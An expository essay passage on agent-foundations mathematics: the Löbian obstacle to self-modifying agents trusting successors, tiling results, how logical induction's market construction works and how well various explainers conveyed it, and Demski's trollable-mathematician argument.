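Formal proof was the only method the researcher knew that might reach such a figure. The student thought that some safe, more human-like form of reasoning probably existed, and he agreed that this was roughly where they differed. So the motivating assumption is that an AI will modify itself many times, that errors will accumulate, and that only something close to proof can keep them rare enough. The first two parts are plausible for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. The third is much weaker, because a proof that B is safe is only as good as the formal definition of "safe" and the description of the world it uses. A mistake in either would pass from one generation to the next even if every proof were valid.

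Another participant defended the research without relying on self-modification. They argued that people seem able to think "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that no formal theory yet captured that kind of reasoning. On this view, human self-trust is a reason to look for such a theory because it suggests that one exists.

### Trust as a belief

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* challenges the definition of trust. A proof system can't guarantee that its symbols match the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling can reason flawlessly and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. So every agent that applies logic to its surroundings already holds an unproved belief that its logic works there. The post calls this a metalogical belief and suggests that the agent test it against experience and revise it when it fails. Once A believes that proofs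 in T are reliable, it can accept such a proof from anyone, including B, which is supposed to remove the obstacle.

A commenter asked how the agent would behave differently. Suppose A's belief is an added axiom that T is sound, giving a larger system T′. A can now trust agents that reason in T, but A reasons in T′ and has no grounds for trusting another agent that does the same. "Meaning, the agent cannot trust itself," the commenter concluded. If the belief is instead that T together with this very belief is sound, adding it as an axiom makes the system inconsistent.

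The post's author answered that the belief stays outside the logic, so A's formal reasoning doesn't change. The author added that B needs no beliefs and only has to produce valid proofs in T for A to rely on them. The commenter replied that if A's reasoning hasn't changed, the proofs in the 2013 paper still apply to A, and asked again for a sketch of the improved agent.

The author's answer works when B is a subordinate that only searches for proofs. It fails when B has to build C, because B then needs the same belief about T that A had, and A needs a reason to trust a B that holds it. Each delegation is one link in the descending chain. Popular accounts tend to describe a single agent building a single successor, which hides the requirement that the successor be able to do the same.

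One reader of the 2013 paper proposed that every agent in the line follow a rule of refusing to build anything that lacks the same rule and the same T. No agent then has to prove that T is sound, because the designers have already decided that it is. The reader acknowledged that this would prevent every agent in the line from improving its basic logic. That may be acceptable for some purposes, but if the designers chose a flawed T, every later generation would inherit the flaw.

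### Proofs of limited length

The argument so far lets T use proofs of any length, but real machines have limited memory and time. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

□ₙC means "T has a proof of C that is at most n characters long". For any fixed n and any statement C, T can prove □ₙC → C, because there are only finitely many strings that short and, in principle, all of them can be checked. If one is a proof of C, then T proves C, and the implication follows. If none is, then □ₙC is false, and the implication again follows. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters, this means checking about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings. Logicians know far shorter proofs of such statements, but these still get longer as n rises.

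So A can approve a B whose proofs stay under a fixed length, if A can complete the proof this requires. If A also has a length limit, that proof must fit within it, so A may be unable to approve a successor with a higher limit.

Critch's theorem applies when one argument has to cover every length limit. Let p(k) be a statement for each whole number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose T proves that, for all sufficiently large k, if p(k) has a proof within the limit f(k), then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. If p(k) says that an agent with k units of memory will act safely, A can't get a general guarantee for ever larger successors just from the fact that each has finite memory. The limit does weaken the obstacle for an agent that only needs to approve successors of one size at a time.

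### Trust without proof

More recent work on tiling drops the requirement of proof. In Demski and colleagues' 2025 paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile.

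The agents in the 2025 paper follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its policy for every situation at once. The theorem assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well a policy does. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Both policies do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues weren't satisfied with this result, because an agent that decides everything at once has no later self to trust.

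Their more ambitious theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same decision rule. It needs five assumptions, one of which is that each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another, called Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the agent expects its future choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

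*Tiling Without Omniscience* examines what happens if that estimate is slightly off. An error of ε in the assumption lets the agent prefer a self-modification by at most ε, so the proof doesn't magnify the error. This doesn't show that the agent will tile, because the error would also have to shrink towards zero as the agent learned, for all the available self-modifications together.

Earlier researchers had found a way for probabilistic agents to form hypotheses about themselves, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. This doesn't solve the problem either, as Demski explained in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). The device lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, which no machine in our universe seems able to do. An agent with such foresight doesn't need to trust a successor it can't predict. For a more realistic account of agents that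 haven't finished thinking, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, though they report that it doesn't yet provide everything their decision theory needs.

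## How much of logical induction can be explained as a prediction market?

Logical induction, on which Demski and colleagues hoped to build, starts from questions such as what probability a reasoner should give to the 87,653rd digit of pi being a 7 before computing it. Most people would say one in ten, because there are ten possible digits and they know of no reason to favour one. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asked readers of the n-Category Café, a mathematics blog, a similar question about digit number 10¹⁰⁰, and pointed out that nothing about the digit is random and that mathematicians hadn't even proved that pi's digits are evenly spread.

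The laws of probability rule out the answer "one in ten". If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Arithmetic can then prove that "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because any statement implies a true one. So the reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument shows that the probability must be zero. Only a reasoner that has already done every calculation can obey these laws.

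Garrabrant and colleagues replace them with a condition that a slower reasoner can meet, which they describe in terms of a market. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens, so a price of 30 cents works as a forecast of 30 per cent. Here the shares are in mathematical sentences.

### The market and its traders

A *deductive process* produces a finite list of proved sentences each day, and the list never shrinks. In the paper's standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem with a Peano arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

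Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and has to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. These prices are its probabilities.

A *trader* is a computer program. On day n it writes an order that sets how many shares of which sentences it will buy or sell. The order may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, and the trader may sell shares it doesn't own. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³.

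A share in an unproved sentence might turn out to be worth a dollar or nothing, so a trader's holdings don't have a single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them separately in every *world* that the deductive process hasn't yet ruled out. A world assigns true or false to each sentence. It must respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the published theorems, but it can be mathematically impossible. For example, some worlds make both "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" true until the deductive process rules that out. The trader's cash plus the value of its shares in one of these worlds is a *plausible value* of its holdings.

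A trader *exploits* the market if its plausible values, taken over all days and all the worlds still open on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the market charges 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its shares are still worthless in some open world. From day 10, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world. By day 110 the trader has spent $55 on shares worth $110, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

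The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor over that deductive process. The criterion relaxes the standard set by an old argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A logical inductor may accept such bets, as long as no efficient trader can keep winning without limit. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the prices on any particular day are reasonable.

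### Profits that nobody ever collects

The analogy works well up to this point, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "illustrative but incomplete". A trader can exploit the market even if none of the shares it buys ever pays out.

Suppose arithmetic can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't prove either one individually. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "one or the other", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every world consistent with what it has published. The trader has then gained at least $5, even though the deductive process will never prove either sentence. If the trader can repeat the purchase forever, it exploits the market.

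A stranger case involves a sentence that arithmetic can't disprove. If its price sinks towards zero, a trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. Because the sentence is never disproved, there is always an open world in which it is true and each share is worth a dollar. The plausible value of the trader's shares therefore has no upper limit. That counts as exploitation, which a logical inductor doesn't allow, so the price can't sink all the way to zero. In a real prediction market the trader would only have tied up a dollar in contracts that never settle, so a reader who takes exploitation to mean making money will get this case wrong.

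### Why the price of a digit settles at ten cents

Suppose the market charges 5 cents for "the nth digit is a 7" for many values of n, and a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader who buys 100 shares spends $5. About ten of the shares pay $1 each, so the trader makes a profit of about $5, or 5 cents a share. The trader can keep doing this indefinitely unless the market raises the price. If the market charged 20 cents, a trader could sell shares instead and make about 10 cents on each. Neither strategy is profitable only when the price is near 10 cents.

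This is the usual explanation, but it needs two corrections. First, the nth digit of pi is too easy to compute. A program can find it in time polynomial in n, so on day n an efficient trader could work out the digit and buy only the winning shares. Prices would then have to move close to $1 for the correct digit and $0 for the others. In the body of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues instead use digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61, and Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

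The other repair concerns the trader's losses. The deductive process takes longer and longer to settle such claims. A trader that buys a share every day at 5 cents might make 1,000 purchases before any of them settles, and in some open world all those shares are worthless. Its worst plausible value is then −$50 and still falling, with no lower bound. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the market under the definition, however good its average will eventually be.

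The trader in the paper's proof therefore never holds more than one share's worth of unsettled claims, so it can never lose more than a dollar on them. It buys when the price is too low, waits for the deductive process to settle the claim, and buys again. Checking whether a claim has been settled might also take too long, so on day n the trader spends only about n steps on each check and treats the claim as unsettled until a check finishes. Every claim settles eventually, so the trader never stops trading for good.

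But this trader buys only a selection of the digits, and the selection depends on the prices and on when earlier claims settled. For the trader to profit, a tenth of the digits *in its selection* have to be 7s. That explains the condition in the theorem, which is stronger than "a tenth of the digits are 7s". Give each claim a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity. An efficient program has to write the rule for each weight, and the rule may depend continuously on the prices up to day n. Let tₙ be 1 if the nth claim is provable and 0 if it isn't. The claims are *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such choice of weights,

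(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p.

The theorem applies to any pseudorandom sequence of claims that an efficient program can write out, provided the deductive process eventually proves or refutes each one. As n grows, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p. When the process later settles that claim, its price moves to $1 or $0.

If a 7 turned up at every tenth place in the sequence and nowhere else, a tenth of the claims would still be true. But a trader could give weight only to every tenth claim, all of which would be true, so the sequence wouldn't be pseudorandom. A market that charged 10 cents throughout would lose 90 cents on each share it sold in those claims. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the Ackermann digits of pi contain no such pattern. The conclusion that a logical inductor gives distant digits a probability of 10 per cent depends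 on that assumption.

### Finding the prices

None of this shows that a market can meet the criterion. The paper's main result is a four-step algorithm that meets it for any deductive process.

1. **List the traders.** No general method can pick out the programs that run in polynomial time. The algorithm instead pairs every program with every polynomial, and runs the program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows. A program that hasn't produced a valid order by then trades nothing. The list includes every efficient trader, and the algorithm starts listening to one more of them each day.

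2. **Limit their budgets.** If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $2 a day, the two together lose money, and the first trader's success disappears in the total. So the algorithm scales down any order that could take a trader past a fixed loss. Suppose a trader with a budget of $4 is already down $3 in its worst open world, and wants ten more shares at 50 cents in a sentence that is false in that world. That would risk $5 when it has $1 left, so it gets only two shares.

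3. **Combine them.** Nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the combined trader includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. Trader number k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If trader 3 with a budget of $4 makes unlimited gains, the combined trader receives 1/128 of them, less at most $2, which is still unlimited.

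4. **Find prices that defeat the combined trader.** On day n the algorithm looks for prices at which today's order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days this comes to less than a dollar. So the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

With a single sentence, it's easy to see why such prices exist. Suppose a trader's order is to buy 3 − 10x shares at a price of x dollars. At 20 cents it buys one share, at 40 cents it sells one, and at 30 cents it does nothing, so the algorithm sets the price at 30 cents. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the price of another, so the algorithm has to find all the prices together.

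Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that adjusts each sentence's price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and stopping at $0 or $1. They admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but it works. With k sentences, a set of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule takes each point to a point in the same cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point unchanged. At those prices, the trader doesn't want to trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can make a profit in any world. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying sets of fractions one after another.

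A stock exchange's opening auction is a better comparison for this step than a prediction market. In the auction, traders submit orders that depend on the price, and the exchange then chooses the price. The algorithm also reads every order before setting any price, and it tries to choose prices at which almost no trader would buy or sell.

### Why a trader can't change its mind suddenly

Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 10 cents and sells one otherwise would violate this requirement. It trades a whole share at every price, so the algorithm can't find a price at which the trader stops. Garrabrant and colleagues ensure continuity by requiring traders to build their orders from a short list of operations on prices, such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger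 of two numbers.

An explanation needs this because without it no algorithm would meet the criterion. For each day n, one can write the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", using the kind of self-reference used for L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose a trader buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has paid 40 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for 60 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. If it waits for each sentence to settle before trading in another, it never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits any market whose prices a computer can calculate.

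A trader with continuous orders has to switch gradually from buying to selling as the price rises. It might buy one share at 49 cents, do nothing at 50 cents, and sell one share at 51 cents. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, and end up so close that no efficient trader can predict whether they will be above or below it.

### Four explanations for outsiders

The computer scientist Aaronson told his readers about the logical induction paper in *Stuff That's Happened*, noting that its question had come up repeatedly in his blog's comments. There was clearly an audience for an explanation shorter than the paper. The table shows how four explainers and one comment treat the parts of the construction that the market analogy doesn't cover.

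| Explainer | Continuity | Budgets | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's announcement (2016) | absent | absent | absent |
| Yuan's post (2016) | absent | absent | absent |
| Oscar Cunningham's comment on that post | explained with an example | absent | named and used |
| Guide for non-mathematicians (2021) | explained | assumed | explained for one price |
| Guide for software engineers (2022) | explained and coded | explained and coded | explained and coded |

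MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announces the result, states the criterion in terms of share prices and lists nine properties of logical inductors. One is that a logical inductor will come to trust a source like the mathematician Ramanujan, whose conjectures are hard to prove but keep turning out to be true. For pi, the announcement uses the Ackermann digits and gives the 10 per cent figure only on the condition that they are hard to predict. It describes its own claims as "all quite vague", and it doesn't explain how a logical inductor achieves the properties it lists.

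The announcement mentions "finite risk tolerance", which is the floor on a trader's losses, but not continuity. Taken literally, its criterion is therefore one that no algorithm can meet. The abstract of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, also omits continuity. Both include the words "very roughly", which signal an omission but don't identify it.

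Yuan wrote for mathematicians and spent more time on the problem than on the solution. The post explains why the laws of probability demand too much, then states the criterion in one good sentence: an efficient bookie can't win arbitrarily large amounts from a logical inductor unless it's willing to risk arbitrarily large amounts. The account of pi is less precise. Yuan wrote that if the probabilities were wrong, a bookie could keep betting on digits and make money "each time", but it would make money only on average, and only if the digits are pseudorandom.

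The post stops before the construction, "just before the fun bit", as the first commenter complained. Cunningham supplied the construction in three paragraphs. He described a super-bookie that combines all the efficient ones, explained why a bookie can't switch sides abruptly at 60 per cent, and used Brouwer's theorem to find probabilities at which the super-bookie doesn't want to bet. His summary is remarkably good for its length, but it leaves out the budgets. Without them, one bookie's losses can outweigh another's winnings, so his claim that the super-bookie wins whenever any efficient bookie can doesn't follow. He also left out the cases in which the super-bookie still buys at $1 or sells at $0. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same simplification in their own overview.

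Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because it resembles something already proved, and the discussion under Yuan's post included the question of whether a logical inductor can detect such analogies. Readers could have used this question to test themselves. Mike Shulman wrote that he had no basis to judge, because he hadn't read how the algorithm worked. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, answered without describing the algorithm. He said that if an efficient program can list pairs of claims that are usually true or false together, the prices in each pair will move together, except where a trader can predict that the claims differ. Readers can work this out from the criterion by imagining a trader that buys the cheaper claim in each pair and sells the more expensive one. Yuan's post therefore contained enough to answer the question, but a worked example of a trader would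 have made the answer much easier to find.

The 2021 guide, written for people without much mathematical training, argues for nearly every property of logical induction by describing a trader that would exploit a market without it. It also explains the construction, including the need for continuity and the exceptions at $1 and $0. For the fixed point, it argues that a continuous order that buys at one price and sells at another must be zero at some price in between, and adds that Brouwer's theorem extends this to many sentences. For budgets, it starts from a list of traders that can each lose at most $1, and acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't obvious how to compile such a list.

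Some of the guide's trades are backwards. Its trader buys high and sells low to exploit a price that never stops oscillating, and buys both of two rival claims when their prices add up to more than a dollar. These mistakes don't damage the argument, because anyone who follows it can see which way the trade should go. One commenter did so for a different reversed trade and corrected it. A second doubted that a trader could profit from an oscillating price without being able to predict it, and was told that the program only needs two fixed thresholds and can wait for the price to cross them. A reader who already understood the criterion said the guide had finally made the construction clear, after the details about continuity had obscured it. These comments are the best evidence for any of the four that people could reason about cases for themselves, though some of the commenters evidently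 knew the subject already.

None of the four mentions the limit on unsettled shares. The 2021 guide comes closest, with a trader whose purchases each settle after exactly ten days, so it never has more than $5 at stake. But its argument about pseudorandom claims infers unlimited profits directly from an average profit. A reader who applied that argument to the Ackermann digits would construct a trader whose losses could be unlimited.

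In April 2021, a notice titled *Alex Flint on “A software engineer’s perspective on logical induction”* advertised a talk that would re-explain logical induction "as a practical alternative to probability". The written guide for software engineers followed in 2022, with working Python code. It treats the criterion as a specification and the algorithm as one program that meets it, much as different sorting programs can put the same list in order. Garrabrant commented that the guide was mostly accurate.

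The guide's main addition is to show a trader's order as a formula, drawn as a tree that the market-making code can read. One reader asked whether a trader really produces a new formula every day. It does, because the code can't solve for today's prices without a formula for how much the trader would buy at each possible price. The guide also shows the combined trader as a grid, with one row for each trader and one column for each budget. In the example at the end, a trader buys one share when the price is below 80 cents, with the quantity falling gradually to zero over a narrow price range. The code searches for a price and finds 80 cents. Readers can change the trader and rerun the code to see how the price changes.

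The code the reader runs isn't quite a logical inductor, though. Listing every possible program would make even a small test infeasible, so the reader supplies the traders by hand, and the resulting prices withstand only those traders. Even then the search is slow. According to the guide, its running time is triply exponential in the number of sentences.

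## What did explaining logical induction reveal about its assumptions?

A market is a logical inductor relative to one deductive process, the program that publishes theorems. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues found does more than this definition requires, because it works for every such program. Their paper contains both facts, but the difference seemed important only after people asked what a logical inductor's prices are like once it has finished learning.

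### One deductive process or all of them

As the days pass, each price settles towards a final value. At these limit prices, every theorem costs a dollar, every refutable sentence costs nothing, and the rest obey the laws of probability. A market that posted the limit prices every day from the start would still fail the logical induction criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by Diffractor, proves that every unchanging list of prices fails it.

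The proof uses a tree of sentences that arithmetic can't settle. Each sentence branches into two on the next level, and exactly one sentence on each level is true. The prices on a level must add up to $1, so the tenth level, with 1,024 sentences, must include one that costs less than a tenth of a cent. Each day, a trader sells back whatever it holds and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence in the tree. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. But on the day it holds the cheap sentence on the tenth level, its shares are worth over $1,000 in any world where that sentence is true. On the twentieth level, they are worth over $1 million. In the world where the cheaper branch is always the true one, the trader's plausible value has no upper limit, which counts as exploitation under the criterion.

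The trader never keeps this money. In that world it is down a dollar on most days, and its value occasionally spikes. The post therefore suggests relaxing the criterion by counting only gains in a set of worlds with positive probability, or only wealth that grows and stays large. Neither change is enough alone. The first fails if every branch costs half as much as the one before it. Each world has one true sentence on every level, and the trader reaches all of them in turn, so its value spikes in every world. Against the second, a commenter sketched a trader that spends 50 cents, then 25 cents and so on, on longer and longer conjunctions, each cheap enough for the money to buy at least one share. If all the conjunctions are true, the trader keeps accumulating shares and its gains last.

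Requiring both conditions lets the limit prices pass. At prices that obey the laws of probability, each share costs exactly its average value across all the worlds, so a trader's average gain is zero. If its losses are limited, its wealth can grow without bound only in worlds with a combined probability of zero.

In the comments on the 2021 guide for non-mathematicians, one reader described Diffractor's result as "pretty troubling". Another commenter, who had done unpublished work on a weaker criterion, found it "puzzling but far from damning". Under the weaker criterion, a trader has to actually make money to count as exploiting the market, and an unchanging list of prices can satisfy the criterion. But someone has to fit the list to one deductive process in advance, which the commenter described as replacing induction with foreknowledge.

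No list can pass for every process. Suppose one deductive process publishes a sentence that arithmetic can't settle as an extra axiom, and another publishes its negation. If the price stays at 50 cents, a trader facing the first process can buy a share every day for half of what it is certain to be worth, and a trader facing the second can sell a share every day that will be worth nothing. No fixed price suits both processes, so a universal pricing rule has to respond to the theorems it receives. The commenter recalled a theorem, proved mostly by the researcher Sam Eisenstat, that any rule meeting the weaker criterion for every process also meets the original one. On this view, which came from the guide's readers rather than the guide itself, the paper was wrong to define its criterion for a single process, because universality is what makes logical induction interesting.

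### What the permitted bets build in

Garrabrant and colleagues consider it a virtue that a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. Abram Demski's *Market Logic I* (2025) objects that this isn't evidence for those laws, because the permitted bets already assume classical logic.

Suppose the market charges 40 cents for a sentence and 50 cents for its negation. A trader buys a share of each for 90 cents. In every world the definition allows, exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth $1. The trader gains 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day. A logical inductor therefore has to move the sum of the two prices towards $1.

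In intuitionistic logic, where truth roughly means having a proof, there can be worlds where neither the sentence nor its negation is true. The pair is worth nothing in such a world, so a trader that buys it every day has unlimited losses and doesn't exploit the market. If the deductive process never settles the sentence, the prices can stay at 40 and 50 cents. Eisenstat has privately worked out an intuitionistic version of logical induction in which the two prices needn't add up to a dollar. Adding the assumption that every sentence is either true or false brings back the classical probabilities.

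"Logical Induction" states the assumption in its definition of a world, which has to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft made the assumption easier to see by letting a trader exchange a share of a sentence and a share of its negation for a dollar. Demski added the consequence that the logic that comes out of the mathematics is the logic someone put into it.

Demski then sketched a market in which the goods need not be sentences, and asked which trades would make sense at any price. Someone who holds a certificate that pays if tomorrow is rainy with a cloudy morning should always be willing to swap it for one that pays if tomorrow is rainy. That trade corresponds to the logical rule that "A and B" implies A. Selling a share one doesn't own works like negation. The seller has to set aside a dollar as security, so the position is worth a dollar minus the price of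 the share. This matches negation in Łukasiewicz logic, where sentences can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Demski didn't define everything in the sketch, but it suggests that a market could support a logic other than classical logic.

### What "timely" means

According to the paper's abstract, if a program only produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this "in a timely manner". Let claim n be "the program's output on input n is below 100", and suppose the deductive process proves each claim n, but not until day 2ⁿ. By the relevant theorem, the price of claim n on day n approaches $1 as n grows.

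"Timely" therefore compares the market with the deductive process. On day 50, the proof of claim 50 is still about a quadrillion days away. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the market already charges nearly a dollar for the claim, although a reader could easily infer this. It gives no such guarantee for any other particular day either. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so every guarantee would still hold even if someone set the price of each of the first billion claims to one cent.

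The paper gives another example of how weak a guarantee about the limit can be. A reasoner might be certain that a program will output 0 and equally certain that it will output 1 until it works out the answer, and its beliefs could still be consistent in the limit. Other theorems in the paper rule out persistent mistakes of this kind across a long series of programs, but they also hold only in the limit.

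The paper's introduction already states that the properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds". Even so, a guide helped at least one reader notice this limitation. It explained that the benefits of logical induction describe how beliefs develop, not what they are like at one moment. The reader replied that they hadn't realised this, though it now seemed obvious.

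### Trust in later prices

The abstract also says that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. The exact theorem needs some notation. On day n, take a sentence φ from a list that an efficient program can write out, a threshold p, and a later day f(n). Let I be 1 if the price of φ on that later day is comfortably above p, and 0 if it is p or lower. In a narrow band just above p, I rises gradually from 0 to 1, for the same reason that traders' orders have to be continuous. Write Eₙ for the average value that the reasoner expects on day n, and count φ as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then

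Eₙ[φ × I] ≥ p × Eₙ[I] − εₙ, where the error εₙ shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its later price for φ will be above 70 cents. It must then give a probability of at least 35 per cent, apart from the error, to "the price will be above 70 cents, and φ is true". Dividing 35 by 50 gives 70 per cent, so if the reasoner will later be at least 70 per cent sure of φ, then φ is at least 70 per cent likely. The theorem is of little use if the reasoner thinks the high price very unlikely, because both probabilities are then close to zero and the error can be larger than either.

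This is a probabilistic relative of □C → C, which a proof system can prove only for sentences it can already prove. A logical inductor can hold the probabilistic version even for sentences to which it doesn't assign high probability. The result therefore makes progress on the Löbian obstacle, but it would still not let the greenhouse agent A build B.

The theorem is about one reasoner's later prices. It covers a successor, B, only if B continues the same calculation with the same theorems, whereas the usual reason for building a successor is to get a better design. The theorem also covers only beliefs. A might accept every probability B assigns and still object to what B does, because B could have different aims. "Logical Induction" states in its introduction that the algorithm doesn't make decisions.

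Even if B shares A's aims, being 99 per cent sure that each action is safe would hardly be enough over a billion actions. A also has to decide about B on a particular day, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the error for that day. One commenter doubted that a logical inductor has beliefs about *its own* future beliefs in the full sense. Its prices concern the output of a certain program, and the theorem doesn't require it to recognise that program as itself.

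Garrabrant and colleagues stated both the theorem and the main limitation, so again explainers discovered neither. Shortening the result to "it trusts its future self" is misleading because, in writing about successors, "trust" means willingness to hand over control.

### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

Demski had tried another way to make a reasoner's future beliefs acceptable to its present self. The reasoner would treat each new proof as evidence and update by Bayes' rule, ruling out the possibilities that the proof excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he showed that someone who chooses which proofs to present can manipulate such a reasoner without lying. He later drew the argument by hand for a talk to an AI safety reading group and published the drawings as *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018).

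In the cartoon's first example, the mathematician gives sentence A a probability of 80 per cent, made up of 30 per cent for "A and B" and 50 per cent for "A but not B". B is a theorem, but the mathematician hasn't noticed. The troll presents a proof that A implies B. Such a proof must exist because anything implies a theorem. The mathematician then strikes out "A but not B", which leaves 30 per cent for A and 20 per cent for its negation, so the new probability of A is 30/50, or 60 per cent.

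Something similar may happen to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this could reasonably make someone less confident in the axiom.

To repeat the trick, the troll needs more theorems to which the mathematician, assuming A, gives a probability of one half or less. Each of them at least halves the odds on A. If no such theorem existed, every provable sentence would get a probability above one half, and every refutable sentence would get one below it, because its negation is provable. A computer could then sort provable sentences from refutable ones by calculating the mathematician's probabilities. Logicians have proved that no program that always halts can do this, so there is always another such theorem.

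The same trick applied to "not A" pushes the probability of A back up. Ten proofs that each halve the odds of A lower its probability from 80 per cent to below 0.4 per cent, and twenty that each double the odds then raise it above 99.9 per cent. The argument assumes that a computer can calculate the mathematician's probabilities, that they are consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem starts with a probability of zero. Demski worried less about malicious trolls than about reasoners that mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order.

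Someone at MIRI suggested that the mathematician's mistake was to ignore how the evidence had reached it. A person who sees only blue balls from a pit should draw different conclusions if someone is picking them out on purpose. Eisenstat's fix, which Demski set out in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, gives the mathematician a simple model of where its evidence comes from. The mathematician assumes that nature draws sentences at random, with a fixed probability μ(S) for each sentence S, and throws away any that contradict earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It treats each published theorem as the next draw. Its probability for a sentence A is the chance that nature will ever draw A.

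Until A is proved or disproved, nature might draw it next. So the probability of A can never fall below μ(A) or rise above 1 − μ(not A), however many implications the troll proves. This holds even if the theorems don't come from random draws, as long as the reasoner assumes they do.

The probability of A also converges. If μ(A) is 1 per cent, we can choose a finite set of sentences large enough that all the sentences outside it have a combined probability of 0.01 per cent. Nature is then about a hundred times as likely to draw A next as to draw any sentence outside the set. Once the troll has revealed all the logical relations it ever will among the sentences in the set, further theorems can hardly change A's probability. A reader of the research post couldn't follow Demski's version of this step and wrote a more careful one.

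### How much of the proof the drawings carried

Readers' comments suggest that the cartoon taught the troll's method fairly well. One reader with little background in the mathematics got a useful gist and didn't feel tricked into thinking they understood more than they did. But several readers had trouble with the points the proof depends on.

One reader asked where the one half came from. The reader was right to question it, because proving that A implies B lowers the probability of A whenever "A but not B" has any probability at all. If the 30 and 50 per cent in the example change places, A still falls, from 80 to about 71 per cent. The one half guarantees that each step is large enough for the steps to add up, but another reader thought the cartoon implied that trolling stops without it.

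The drawings also label sentences "true" and "false", but the argument is about "provable" and "refutable" sentences. A reader asked how A could provably imply a truth that nobody can prove. After someone explained the labels, the same reader objected that a program could surely separate provable sentences from refutable ones. A search for proofs does separate them, but it runs forever on sentences that are neither. The reader accepted this after another commenter added that the program has to halt on every sentence.

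One commenter pointed out that even with the fix, a troll can still cause swings between 1 and 99 per cent for all but finitely many sentences. Fewer than a hundred sentences can have a μ above 1 per cent, because the probabilities add up to 1. Someone else asked whether beliefs within these bounds meant anything, and a commenter had to supply the argument that they settle down in the limit. The same commenter called the fix "a bit cheaty", since the reasoner never learns from a troll's behaviour and always expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed lottery.

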